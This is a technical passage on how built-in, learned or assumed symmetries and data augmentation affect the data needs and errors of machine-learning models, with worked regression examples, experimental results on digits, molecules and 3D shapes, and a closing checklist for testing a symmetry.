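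Lawrence and colleagues give the expected excess error of ordinary regression, meaning the squared error beyond the unavoidable noise. With n examples, d features and noise variance σ², it is

σ²d / (n − d − 1).

The formula assumes that the features are jointly Gaussian with covariance Σ. If X is the matrix of training inputs, the errors in the estimated weights have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, and the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1). A new input also has covariance Σ, so the expected squared error of its prediction is σ² · trace(ΣΣ⁻¹)/(n − d − 1), which equals σ²d/(n − d − 1) because ΣΣ⁻¹ is the d×d identity matrix.

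The error of a regression that uses the symmetry follows the same formula, with d₀, the number of invariant features, in place of d. With noise variance 1 and 50 examples, using the symmetry reduces the error from 20/29 (about 0.69) to 5/44 (about 0.11). Without the symmetry, reaching 5/44 requires 197 examples, found by solving 20/(n − 21) = 5/44.

| Examples | Error without the symmetry | Error with it | Examples needed to match it without the symmetry |
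|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.00 | 0.26 | 97 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 197 |
| 200 | 0.11 | 0.026 | 797 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.0050 | 3,997 |

At every training set size, a model without the symmetry needs almost four times as much data to reach the same error. But the absolute difference in error shrinks from 4.7 to 0.015 as the training set grows, so someone with 1,000 examples may not care about the difference.

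Augmentation gives the same saving. Lawrence and colleagues show that regression on all transformed copies of each example (four here) produces exactly the same weights as regression on the invariant features. This holds even if the original inputs are not evenly spread over their orbits.

Averaging the predictions after ordinary training works less well, because the regression still has to estimate all 20 weights. With symmetric data, the error is 5/29, or about 0.17. If the invariant features are strongly correlated with the others, the error can be higher than without using the symmetry.

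These formulas require more examples than features. Most neural networks are trained with fewer examples than features, and augmentation can then raise the error even when the labels are perfectly symmetric.

### Smooth functions

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) calculated the gain for kernel regression, the similarity-based method in Perin and Deny's theory, assuming only that the true function is smooth and invariant. For a finite group, the symmetry effectively multiplies the number of examples by the size of the group, which is four for quarter turns. This is in line with the regression above.

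A continuous group can do more, because it lowers the dimension of the problem. Without a symmetry, the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to

n^(−s/(s + d/2)),

where d is now the dimension of the space of inputs and s measures how smooth the function is. With s = 3 and d = 4, the error shrinks as n^(−0.6), and cutting it to a tenth takes 46 times as much data. If the symmetry removes two of the four dimensions, the error shrinks as n^(−0.75), and the same improvement takes 22 times as much. There is also a constant factor that depends on the volume of the space of orbits.

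The assumptions are strong, and photographs of upright digits meet almost none of them. The inputs are assumed to be spread evenly over a closed space without edges, such as the surface of a sphere, and the group to move points around without stretching the space. The labels are assumed to be exactly invariant apart from independent noise.

The method also has to average over the whole group. For the reorderings of ten items, that means 3,628,800 terms, and the number grows faster than exponentially as items are added.

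### A symmetry that is slightly wrong

Petrache and Trivedi's 2023 paper on approximation and generalisation covers symmetries that hold only approximately. A more symmetric model needs less data, but it cannot fit the part of the target function that breaks the symmetry. The paper's bounds relate the best equivariance error for the model to the equivariance error in the data.

The regression example shows the trade-off in numbers. Suppose the four weights at each distance differ slightly, and the differences contribute a variance of b² to the answer. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the regression with five weights has an excess error of

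b² + (1 + b²) · 5/(n − 6).

The first term is the asymmetry that five equal weights cannot fit. The asymmetry also acts as extra noise while the model estimates those weights, which is why the second term contains b².

With 50 examples, this regression beats the one with 20 weights when b² is below 0.52. With 200 examples the limit is 0.084, and with 1,000 it is 0.015. Imposing an imperfect symmetry can therefore help with a small dataset but hurt with a large one from the same source. This is a good reason to learn the degree of symmetry from the data, as the relaxed networks do.

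Imposing an approximate symmetry also takes much less computation than imposing an exact one. Tahmasebi and Weber proved that the gap is exponential for methods that average over transformed copies. Under standard conditions, the number of copies needed is proportional to the size of the group for exact symmetry, but only to its logarithm for approximate symmetry. For the reorderings of ten items, the logarithm is about 15. This result doesn't imply that an approximate symmetry needs exponentially fewer training examples, because it concerns only computation.

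### Imposing exact symmetry without averaging

Averaging a function over a group makes it exactly invariant, but the running time grows linearly with the size of the group. *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to get exact invariance, with a running time that does not depend on the size of the group, even if the group is infinite.

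Their method represents a function as a list f of r coefficients. A transformation g acts on the list as a matrix D(g), so invariance under g is the linear condition D(g)f = f. Many of these conditions are redundant. In the example with 20 weights, the condition for a half turn makes opposite weights equal and leaves ten free. The condition for a quarter turn leaves five free and already implies the half-turn condition.

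The algorithm draws random transformations and keeps each one only if it reduces the number of free coefficients. It can keep at most r of them, because each removes at least one free coefficient. Soleymani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a number of draws roughly proportional to r² is enough to impose the whole symmetry. The last step finds the list of coefficients that is closest to the ordinary estimate among those satisfying all the conditions.

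When r is fixed, the error is proportional to the number of invariant coefficients divided by n, which is the best possible rate. For smooth functions in general, the guarantee only matches the rate for regression without symmetry. The sharper rate of Tahmasebi and Jegelka still depends on averaging over the group, and nobody knows whether a fast algorithm can reach it.

### The cost of discovering the symmetry

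The same paper covers the case where the symmetry is unknown. The user supplies a finite group of candidate transformations, and the algorithm searches it for the subgroup that leaves the answer unchanged.

Suppose the candidates are the 12 rotations by multiples of 30°, and only the four multiples of 90° are true symmetries. The algorithm

1. fits a function with no symmetry,
2. draws a random candidate g and fits a second function that is invariant under g,
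3. compares the two on held-out examples and accepts g unless it raises the error by more than a small threshold,
4. repeats this for other candidates, then fits a final function that is invariant under all the accepted ones.

A 90° turn passes because the second function can still fit the answer, while a 30° turn fails because it forces the function to treat different directions alike. The algorithm doesn't need to test every member of the subgroup, because a few random members usually generate the rest. If a fraction κ of the candidates are true symmetries, it needs only about (log |G|)/κ draws, where |G| is the size of the group.

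Soleymani and colleagues prove that this method finds the right subgroup with high probability. They state that, for a fixed number of coefficients, the final function then has the same optimal error rate as if the symmetry had been known from the start. However, the guarantee also requires validation data, which is easy to overlook.

If the true function changes only slightly under a 30° turn, the algorithm needs many held-out examples to notice. To rule out extreme cases, the theorem assumes that nature picks the function at random, with no preferred direction, from all those with the true symmetry. Even then, the guaranteed difference in error is only on the order of

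R²δ² / (T²d_H),

where R² is the squared size of the function, δ the permitted chance of failure, T the number of candidates tested and d_H the number of coefficients that the true symmetry leaves free. With δ = 0.1, T = 20 and d_H = 5, this is five millionths of R², times an unspecified constant. The held-out set has to be large enough to detect such a difference, and it could easily be far larger than a training set of 50.

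That is a worst case, and most functions would show a clearer difference. But it means that someone who knows the symmetry can need less data than a method that has to discover it. The proof covers only finite groups, so it does not apply to methods such as LieAugmenter that learn generators of continuous groups.

### Training a generative model on fewer images

Allingham and colleagues measured the saving from a learned symmetry directly. They combined the SGM with a variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder with random codes that can also generate new images. They compared four versions:

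- a plain VAE,
- a VAE with fixed augmentation, which rotates digits by up to 15° either way, scales them by up to 10% and shifts them by up to two pixels,
- AugVAE, which trains on new versions of each digit drawn from the SGM's learned distribution,
- InvVAE, which replaces each digit with its prototype during both training and testing.

The training sets contained 50,000, 37,500, 25,000 or 12,500 MNIST digits. In some tests, each digit was also rotated once by a random angle before training. Each digit kept that angle throughout training, so this was not augmentation. The rotation makes the task harder because the same number of digits has to cover a wider range of angles.

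The plain VAE did worse with fewer training digits and with more rotation. AugVAE did just as well with a quarter of the training digits as with all of them. With small rotations and the full training set, the two models performed almost identically, as we would expect if the learned augmentation mainly makes up for missing examples.

The fixed augmentation helped on small training sets but made the VAE substantially worse on large ones. It applies the same range of changes to every digit, so it rotates some already tilted digits too far and pushes others out of the frame. The SGM avoids this by measuring each digit's transformation from its prototype.

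InvVAE scored about 500 nats higher than the other versions. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and each extra nat multiplies the probability density the model assigns to an image by about 2.7. Spread over the 784 pixels of a digit, the difference is about 0.64 nats per pixel. Rotation barely affected InvVAE's scores, and halving the training set changed them by less than 10%.

Some of this gain may come from blurring rather than from needing less data. Turning a digit into its prototype blurs it slightly, and smoother images are easier for a VAE to predict. AugVAE is the cleaner test because it scores the original images.

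The result also held on GalaxyMNIST, a set of galaxy photographs, where AugVAE beat the plain VAE and did about as well with 3,500 training images as with 7,000. On the PatchCamelyon tissue images, AugVAE was no better than the plain VAE with little data and worse with more, probably because the SGM had learned the wrong distribution of rotations.

All these scores measure how well a model predicts images. A better likelihood does not guarantee better classification, and Allingham and colleagues leave augmentation for classifiers to future work.

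A fair count must also include the data used to learn the symmetry. The SGM learned from the same reduced training sets as the VAE, with no extra training images. The authors tuned both models' settings on a further 10,000 digits, almost as many as the smallest training set, but the search was much larger for the SGM. For each training size and random seed, it covered 144 combinations of settings for the SGM's first network and 288 for its second, compared with 36 for a VAE.

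The tuning searches for the digit experiment also took 69 days on a single A100 graphics processor, 42 of them for the SGM. Spending that much computing time makes sense when images are scarce, but collecting more images of digits would often be cheaper.

### Predicting the properties of molecules

The closest evidence for a prediction task comes from QM9, a dataset of about 133,000 small organic molecules with properties calculated from quantum mechanics. Santos-Escriche and colleagues used LieAugmenter to predict the energy of each molecule's highest occupied orbital (HOMO), which does not depend on the molecule's orientation. The average error was 52.7 meV without augmentation, 37.1 with LieAugmenter and 36.5 with oracle augmentation, so the learned symmetry gave 96% of the improvement of the true one.

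These figures compare errors, so they do not show how many extra molecules would give the same improvement. It is also surprising that rotation helps at all, because the molecules in QM9 are already aligned. In Lawrence and colleagues' test for distributional symmetry, the network was right 98.3% of the time.

In the same study, augmentation helped or did little harm for most QM9 properties, even when the test molecules kept their original orientation. The benefit was larger on QM7b, a set of 7,211 smaller molecules. Augmentation during training roughly halved the error in predicting the dipole moment, which describes how charge is distributed in a molecule, from 100 to 52 thousandths of an atomic unit. An equivariant network had an error of 41.

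Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the saving comes from small groups of atoms, which can appear at many angles in different molecules even if the whole molecules are aligned. When they cut the QM9 molecules into local neighbourhoods, a network could tell rotated neighbourhoods from unrotated ones only 65.9% of the time. A model that recognises the same group of atoms at any angle has many more examples of it to learn from. The researchers haven't shown that this causes the improvement, but it would explain why a symmetry can save data on a dataset where whole inputs always have the same pose.

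### Whether more data and compute remove the advantage

Many researchers expect built-in symmetries to matter less as datasets and networks grow. Richard Sutton made the best-known version of this argument in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", where he wrote that general methods with more computation tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge. A prominent example is AlphaFold's move from strict equivariance to augmentation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (2025) gives another example, EScAIP, which it describes as the state of the art for predicting the forces between atoms even though the network does not strictly enforce rotational symmetry.

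*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument on simulated objects that fall and collide. It compared a standard transformer with one equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. Each network predicted the objects' next positions from their positions at the previous two moments.

To measure the effect of dataset size, the authors fixed the amount of computation and varied the number of distinct examples by a factor of 100,000. The equivariant network's advantage was largest on the smallest datasets. Augmentation closed this gap when the ordinary network trained on the same examples thousands of times, because the network saw each example in a new orientation every time. When each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network still performed better.

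To study computation, they gave both networks practically unlimited data and training budgets of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The best test loss L for a budget C was approximately

L = 1.03 / C^0.268 for the ordinary network,

L = 0.14 / C^0.236 for the equivariant network.

At 10¹⁸ operations, the equivariant network's loss is about half the ordinary network's, and the ordinary network would need about 12 times the computation to match it. Brehmer and colleagues describe the advantage as roughly constant. Taken literally, the formulas imply that the ratio of the ordinary network's loss to the equivariant network's falls from 2.3 to 1.8 over the range they tested and reaches 1 at around 10²⁷ operations, 100 million times their largest budget. The exponents are too uncertain to tell whether the ordinary network would ever catch up.

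The 12-fold advantage is in counted operations and may not make training 12 times faster, because the equivariant network uses many small operations that graphics processors handle inefficiently. According to the authors, two models with the same operation count could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time, which would cancel most of the benefit.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network to predict molecular energies and forces from 34 million examples, each used once. The error followed a power law for every network, but it fell faster for networks with more elaborate equivariant features. The gap therefore widened with scale, whether they counted operations or hours on identical hardware.

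This is the strongest evidence that scale does not remove the advantage, but symmetry may not be the whole cause, because the networks also differ in depth and in how many atoms they handle at once. In eSEN, an equivariant design, raising the order of the geometric features from 2 to 4 made the error fall faster. Both versions are fully equivariant, so this improvement must come from the richer features.

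If the kernel theory is a fair guide to neural networks, it also gives a reason to doubt that rotational symmetry changes the exponent by much. A molecule with 20 atoms has 60 coordinates, and rotations in three dimensions remove only three of them.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried teaching the symmetry to an unconstrained network through an additional loss on rotated copies, but this did not match built-in equivariance. The result is consistent with those of Brehmer and colleagues, because the main experiments in both papers used each example only once. Augmentation makes up for missing examples, so it helps little when new ones keep arriving. The finding matters for LieAugmenter, which relies on a similar loss.

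*Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) makes the same distinction between data and computation. It counts how many examples a network needs to reach a target accuracy with and without a built-in rotation symmetry. The paper finds that the symmetry saves data and parameters but not computation, because the network has to process every rotated copy. Building in the symmetry helps when data are scarce, but makes no difference or hurts when computation or memory is the limit. The count can't show whether the symmetric network needs fewer examples because it can represent fewer functions or because it is easier to train.

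Results for small datasets do not always favour built-in symmetry either. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* reports recent work in which, contrary to the usual expectation, augmentation sometimes gave better accuracy when data were scarce, while networks that canonicalise each local part of a molecule improved faster as data grew. The tutorial also notes that equivariant networks are difficult to train, and that training them can take more of a developer's time than the saved data are worth.

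The experiments by Brehmer and colleagues and by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh use physical problems whose symmetry is exact and known in advance. A learned symmetry has to be accurate before it can save any data, and its errors matter more as the dataset grows, as the regression with unequal weights showed. Neither study tests how well a learned symmetry works on large datasets.

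## What happens when the assumed symmetry is wrong

An assumed symmetry can fail to hold for the labels, as when rotating a printed 6 turns it into a 9, or only for the distribution of the data, as when all the chairs in a dataset stand upright. In the first case, a model that enforces the symmetry has a minimum error that training cannot remove. The second case is harder to reason about, because ignoring a preferred orientation can reduce accuracy a lot or not at all.

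### Sorting transformations one by one

The 2023 theory of Wang and colleagues sorts each pair of an input x and a transformation g separately. Let p(x) be the probability density of the inputs and f(x) the correct answer. For an x that can occur, equivariance under g is

- correct if g·x can also occur and f(g·x) = g·f(x),
- incorrect if g·x can also occur but f(g·x) ≠ g·f(x),
- extrinsic if p(g·x) = 0, so g·x never occurs.

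Rotations of a single digit can fall under all three categories. In a dataset of upright printed digits that lean by a few degrees, turning a 6 by 5° is correct, turning it by 180° is incorrect because it gives a 9, and turning it by 90° is extrinsic.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) used an earlier version of this scheme that classified the symmetry once for a whole dataset, so a single mismatched pair made the symmetry incorrect. It concluded that incorrect symmetry always harms learning, while extrinsic symmetry may help. Classifying by pairs instead allows one dataset to contain a mixture of types. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) uses the same pairwise definitions to study how far an equivariant network's confidence can be trusted.

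### The smallest possible error

An invariant classifier has to give every member of an orbit the same label. If it chooses the label y, it is wrong on every member with a different label. The best it can do is to choose the label with the most probability behind it, which leaves an error of

k(Gx) = min over y of Σ p(z)·1[f(z) ≠ y], summed over all z in the orbit of x.

The bracket 1[…] equals 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. Summing k over all orbits gives the lowest error rate any invariant classifier can reach. For continuous groups, an integral replaces the sum.

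Wang and colleagues give an example with four inputs, A, B, C and D, and a transformation that swaps A with B and C with D. A has probability 0.3, B has 0.4, and their labels differ. C and D share a label and have the remaining 0.3 between them. A network invariant to this transformation must give A and B the same label. Using A's label for both gives an error of 40%, and using B's gives 30%. The network can label C and D correctly, so its minimum error is 30%. A network without the symmetry could label all four inputs correctly.

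The minimum error depends on how often the mismatched inputs occur. If A had probability 0.01 and B had 0.69, their labels would conflict just as much, but the minimum error would be only 1%.

For regression with squared error, an invariant network's best answer on an orbit is the mean of the correct answers, and its minimum error is their variance. Suppose smoke rises at speed 1.0 in three orientations of a room and 1.4 in the fourth, all equally likely. The network does best by predicting 1.1, with an error of (3 × 0.1² + 0.3²)/4 = 0.03. If the answer is a direction that should turn with the input, the minimum error is the variance of the correct answers after they are all turned back to a common orientation. Relaxed networks can get below this minimum because they do not have to give matching answers.

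### Digits, reflections and class-dependent harm

Wang and colleagues tested the bound by comparing an ordinary convolutional network with a network that is invariant to 90-degree rotations and reflections. The table gives their accuracies in per cent.

| Digit | Printed, ordinary | Printed, invariant | Handwritten, ordinary | Handwritten, invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 91.8 |
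| 5 | 92.9 | 93.5 | 98.5 | 95.0 |
| 6 | 94.9 | 63.1 | 98.0 | 93.7 |
| 8 | 93.7 | 95.9 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| 9 | 96.1 | 76.2 | 96.8 | 95.3 |
| All ten | 96.6 | 92.5 | 98.2 | 96.2 |

For printed digits, the predicted minimum error is 10%, because 6s and 9s make up a fifth of the data and an invariant network should get half of them wrong. The measured error was lower, at 7.5%, because the theorem applies only to exact copies, and in some fonts an upside-down 9 differs slightly from a 6. The handwritten 6s and 9s differ more, and the invariant network usually distinguished them.

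The largest loss on handwriting is on the 2s, because reflection can make a 2 look like a 5. The standard warning is that rotation can turn a 6 into a 9, and someone who checked only the rotations would have missed the problem with the 2s.

Overall accuracy on handwriting fell by about two points, but the effect differed between digits, with accuracy falling almost seven points for 2s and rising slightly for 8s. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun made this point more generally in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation Are Class Dependent* (2022). Allingham and colleagues cite that paper among the work showing that learned augmentations should differ between classes, which supports their choice of a separate distribution for each prototype.

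The bound also held in a robot simulation with two tasks. In the stacking task, the robot puts a triangle on a cube, and mirroring the scene should mirror the movement. In the sorting task, it pushes a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, whichever side they start on, so mirroring the movement is wrong. A mirror-equivariant network mirrors its movement in both tasks, so it should succeed at most half the time on sorting. If a fraction c of the tasks are stacking, its best possible success rate is c + (1 − c)/2. The measured rates stayed close to this bound as c varied, while an ordinary network did about equally well on every mixture.

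### When the transformed inputs never occur

Extrinsic symmetry adds nothing to the minimum error, because inputs that never occur cannot be misclassified. It can still make the task harder to learn. Wang and colleagues give an example with four points in three dimensions:

| Point | Label |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | + |
| (1, 1, 1) | + |
| (0, 1, −1) | − |
| (1, 0, −1) | − |

(These coordinates are one way to realise their picture.) The sign of the third coordinate gives the label, so a flat plane separates the two classes. A linear classifier that must be invariant to flipping that sign has to ignore the third coordinate, even though none of the flipped points is in the data and so no labels conflict. The other two coordinates form the exclusive-or pattern, and no straight line gets more than three of the four points right.

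A more flexible network could learn the exclusive-or pattern, so the wrong symmetry makes the problem harder here but not impossible. In a larger version, the classes were two interleaved spirals at different heights. The ordinary network needed only a horizontal plane to separate them, but a height-invariant network had to trace the spirals, and its accuracy fell as the proportion of this data in the mixture increased.

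Assuming the wrong symmetry can greatly reduce performance. Wang and colleagues repeated the robot's sorting task with the two sides of the workspace in different shades of grey, the left drawn from one set of five shades and the right from another. The mirror image of a scene therefore never appeared in the data, and a mirror-equivariant network could in principle use the shades to tell the sides apart. It succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network, which can distinguish left from right directly.

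Lawrence and colleagues prove that equivariant networks cannot learn what the original orientations of training examples might reveal about their labels. If the loss is invariant, rotating each example by its own arbitrary angle, and its label to match, leaves the network's loss unchanged for any setting of its weights. The gradients are then also unchanged, so training on either version of the data from the same initial weights gives identical weights at every step.

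Extrinsic symmetry is common, since any dataset of aligned objects has it under most rotations. Knowing that a symmetry is extrinsic does not tell us whether it will help, so Lawrence and colleagues use two measurements to investigate whether the orientations carry useful information.

### Telling original data from transformed data

Their classifier test, which trains a small network to tell untouched examples from randomly transformed ones, measures how strongly the data are aligned. Its ceiling for a finite group comes from a short calculation. Suppose a digit occurs in orientation i with probability θᵢ in the original data. After a random quarter turn, every orientation has probability 1/4. The best classifier guesses whichever source makes the orientation more likely, and its accuracy is

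1 − ½ Σᵢ min(1/4, θᵢ).

If all the digits are upright, only one term is non-zero, and the ceiling is 1 − 1/8 = 87.5%. If half are upright and half upside down, the ceiling is 1 − ½(1/4 + 1/4) = 75%. On MNIST, the trained classifier reached the 87.5% ceiling. Continuous groups have a ceiling of 100%, because a random rotation almost never leaves an object in exactly its usual orientation.

| Dataset | Test accuracy |
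|---|---|
| Catalyst surfaces with an attached molecule (OC20) | 99.3% |
| QM9 molecules | 98.3% |
| Aspirin in simulated motion | 97.9% |
| ModelNet40 object shapes | 93.9% |
| QM7b molecules | 89.7% |
| Ethanol in simulated motion | 79.8% |

Elsewhere in the paper, the ModelNet40 figure varies between 92.5% and 96.6%, which does not affect the conclusion. Much of the alignment comes from software rather than nature. The program that generated the QM9 structures has options that align molecules by default, and the catalyst surfaces all lie flat in the same plane.

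The test also works for symmetries other than rotation. In one dataset of crystals written out as text, the order of the atoms should not matter, yet a classifier distinguished the original order from a shuffled one 95% of the time. This may explain an earlier report that shuffling the atoms made a language model worse at generating crystals.

A high score shows that the data are aligned, but not that the alignment matters for the task. When the two spirals lie at the same height, the test scores 75%, although height is then unrelated to the label. A low score can also mislead. When the spirals are at different heights, height determines the label, but the test scores only about 50%. To detect that a point has moved to the wrong height, the classifier would have to know which spiral it belongs to, which is the original problem.

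### Whether orientation predicts the label

A separate label test measures how well an input's orientation predicts its label. A small equivariant network with random, untrained weights assigns each input an orientation, and another network tries to predict the label from that orientation alone. The researchers repeat this after rotating every input at random, which destroys any link between orientation and label. If the ratio of the two results is near 1, orientation carries little information about the task.

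The orientation network stays untrained because, when Lawrence and colleagues trained it on molecules, it could learn the dipole moment itself and pass it on in its output.

On ModelNet40, the network predicted an object's class from its orientation with 12.5% accuracy, compared with 8.9% after random rotation, a ratio of 1.41. The ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for the QM9 properties shown and 1.03 for QM7b dipole moments.

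The test has no established threshold above which a symmetry should be expected to hurt. Its results on MNIST were poor, partly because four orientations are too few to identify ten digits. With continuous rotations, by contrast, a precise orientation might be unique to one object, so a large enough network could memorise labels from it.

### ModelNet40 and QM7b

ModelNet40 contains 12,311 computer models of objects such as chairs and tables in 40 classes, and rotating an object does not change its class. QM7b's dipole moments are vectors that rotate with the molecule. Both datasets are strongly aligned and have labels consistent with rotational symmetry, but augmentation has opposite effects in the two.

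| Training | ModelNet40 accuracy, original test set | ModelNet40 accuracy, rotated test set | QM7b dipole error, original | QM7b dipole error, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 78.1% | 16.9% | 100 | 161 |
| Rotation augmentation | 62.0% | 62.4% | 52 | 53 |
| Equivariant network | 60.1% | 60.1% | 41 | 41 |

Augmentation lowered accuracy on the original ModelNet40 objects by 16 points, though the size of the drop depends on the network. With a larger transformer, accuracy fell by 7.7 points, from 84.5% to 76.8%.

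When the test objects are rotated, the ModelNet40 network trained without augmentation classifies only about one in six correctly. Whether augmentation is a mistake therefore depends on how objects will be oriented in use. A warehouse robot that sees chairs lying on their sides needs the network trained with augmentation, which has 62.4% accuracy, while a program that sorts a catalogue of aligned models would do better with the one trained without it, which has 78.1%.

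The label test correctly flags ModelNet40, which has the higher ratio, but it does not account for the full 16 points. Orientation alone raises guessing accuracy only from 8.9% to 12.5%, so most of its value would have to come in combination with shape. Augmentation also makes the task harder, because a network of the same size has to recognise each object from every side. The equivariant network does not have this difficulty and still scored 60.1%, but it has a different design and might be weaker on this task for other reasons.

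An experiment on the molecules isolates the cause much better. Lawrence and colleagues rotated every QM7b molecule so that its dipole moment pointed along the vertical axis. An ordinary network then had to predict only the dipole's magnitude, and its error fell from 100 to 37. The equivariant network could not use the alignment and stayed at 41. The molecules and the physics were unchanged, so the drop in the ordinary network's error must come from the link between orientation and dipole moment. The difference between 37 and 41 is small, though, given a standard deviation of two or three across runs.

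### Why augmentation can hurt even with symmetric labels

Linear regression shows how this can happen. With more examples than features, augmentation always helps if the labels are exactly invariant. Lawrence and colleagues also study the case with more features than examples, which is closer to modern networks. Many sets of weights then fit the training labels perfectly, and the regression selects the one with the smallest norm.

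The simulation has 100 examples and 500 features, 200 of them invariant. The correct answer depends only on invariant features. Fifty of the invariant features are each strongly positively correlated with a non-invariant one, while all other combinations of features hardly vary. In a furniture dataset, for example, the shape of a backrest might be invariant and its height above the floor might not be, but the two would be correlated if all the chairs were upright.

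Their formulas give the expected error beyond the unavoidable noise for very large problems with these proportions. The figures below assume that the squares of the true weights sum to 1 and that the noise variance is 0.25.

| | All features unrelated | Fifty strongly linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Without augmentation | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| With augmentation | 0.75 | 0.50 |

When the invariant and non-invariant features are unrelated, augmentation removes 300 useless features, and the regression finds the correct weights more easily. When they are linked, the non-invariant features carry the same information as their invariant partners, so removing them helps little. Removing them can also hurt, because a regression that fits every training label exactly has to fit the noise too, and this does the least damage when the noise is spread over directions in which the inputs hardly vary. Augmentation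 reduces the number of such directions from 450 to 150.

The theorem behind this applies when the features are normally distributed, there is no penalty on the weights, and there are more invariant features than examples. It holds in the limit where the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. In the limit of very strong links, augmentation is always worse if there are fewer linked pairs than examples.

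When the number of pairs d_c exceeds the number of examples n, both methods have the same bias. According to the paper, augmentation then has the larger variance if d₀ − d_c/2 < n/2, where d₀ is the number of invariant features. This condition can never hold, because d₀ > d_c > n. The formulas in the proof give d/2 instead of n/2 on the right-hand side, where d is the total number of features, so the printed condition looks like a mistake.

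The result proves that augmentation can be unsafe even when the labels are symmetric. It does not explain the difference between ModelNet40 and QM7b, since nobody has measured whether their features are linked in this way.

### What local structure might explain

The label test may explain why augmentation hurts on ModelNet40, but not why it helps on molecules that are already aligned. Lawrence and colleagues propose that it helps because small groups of atoms recur at many angles. In the classifier test, these groups were much less aligned than whole molecules.

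In a further check, a network trained to estimate the random rotation applied to a molecule was off by 13.5° for whole molecules and 53.7° for neighbourhoods. A random guess would be off by about 126° on average, so the neighbourhoods also have preferred orientations, though weaker ones.

The explanation looks incomplete for ModelNet40. A patch of 10 points from one of its objects scores 55.6% on the classifier test, lower than the 65.9% for molecular neighbourhoods. The score rises to 81.5% for 100 points and 96.6% for all 1,024. So the small parts of furniture also occur at many angles, yet augmentation still hurts performance. Ten points may be too few to show an orientation, or a local patch of a chair may carry less information about the answer than a group of atoms does.

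A direct test would keep the molecules aligned and vary only how freely their local parts are oriented, then measure the benefit of augmentation. Lawrence and colleagues did not run this test, and they say a causal link is difficult to establish. Still, because the molecules were already in a standard pose, their results imply that equivariance has some benefit here beyond providing one.

### Whether learning the symmetry protects against these errors

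The effect of a wrong symmetry depends on what the method learns from. Augerino and LieAugmenter use labels, so a transformation that turns 6s into 9s raises their loss. Rotating an upright chair doesn't change its label, so they have no comparable signal against it. The SGM learns how objects vary in the data, so it should leave upright chairs upright, but it doesn't use labels and has no way to detect that two similar pictures have different ones.

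Lawrence and colleagues tried a simple way to limit augmentation to orientations that occur in the data, using the network already trained for the classifier test. For each image, they kept only the quarter turns for which the network gave at least a 45% probability that the result was an original. A perfect network would give 0% for an orientation that never occurs, 50% for each of four equally common orientations, and 80% for the only orientation that occurs. On 1,000 digits, this method came close to the better of full augmentation and no augmentation, whether all the digits were rotated, none were, or only the 3s, 4s and 5s were. They have not shown that it works on ModelNet40, where the choice between full augmentation and none matters more.

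Learned symmetries can also fail by merging classes, as when the SGM treats a 7 as a 2 or gives a 6 and a 9 the same prototype. A classifier that receives only the prototype is invariant, so the minimum error from mixed orbits applies to it. If the classifier also receives the inferred transformation, it loses no information in principle, because the image can be reconstructed from the prototype and the transformation.

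RECON can also merge classes, but in a different way. In its theory, Urbano and colleagues put two images in the same class if a chain of images connects them and each image is within a small distance of the next. A few ambiguous digits could form such a chain between the 4s and the 9s and join the two classes. The working version avoids these chains by taking a fixed number of nearest neighbours.

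The candidate transformations can leave out the true symmetry. If a dataset contains mirrored copies of each object but the candidates are only shifts, rotations and scalings, an object and its mirror image usually get separate prototypes. The method then misses the symmetry with no sign that it has done so. It is worse when the method substitutes a similar transformation for the true one. Slant in handwriting is a shear, which is not among the SGM's five transformations for images. Rotating a thin 1 looks much the same as slanting it, so the model would probably represent slant as rotation. LieAugmenter made a similar substitution with the function that was symmetric only under multiples of 60°.

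Allingham and colleagues say the SGM's main limitation is that the user must specify the candidate transformations. Specifying a very broad set can also cause errors, as it did on the PatchCamelyon tissue images. Rotating a square image by any angle other than a multiple of 90° pushes its corners out of the frame (17% of its area at 45°), which damages images that have no empty margin.

### Checks in order

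These results suggest an order for testing a symmetry before relying on it.

1. Check the labels. Transform some examples, find the original examples that they most resemble, and count how often the labels disagree. This gives a rough idea of the minimum error. Wang and colleagues' exact bound needs the probability density of the data, which is rarely known.
2. Run the classifier test for alignment. A high score means that the symmetry will discard orientation information.
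3. Run the label test whatever the alignment score was, because the spirals show that useful alignment can escape the classifier test. A ratio well above 1 is a warning against full augmentation.
4. Decide whether transformed inputs will occur in use, and measure accuracy on both the original and the transformed test set. On ModelNet40, either number alone would have given the wrong advice to somebody.
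5. Train with and without the symmetry and compare the results class by class. If some classes gain and others lose, a range learned for each class or a relaxed network is worth trying.
6. For a learned symmetry, look at the prototypes for merged classes and missing edges, and repeat the training from several random starts. A spurious generator can look clean in any single run.
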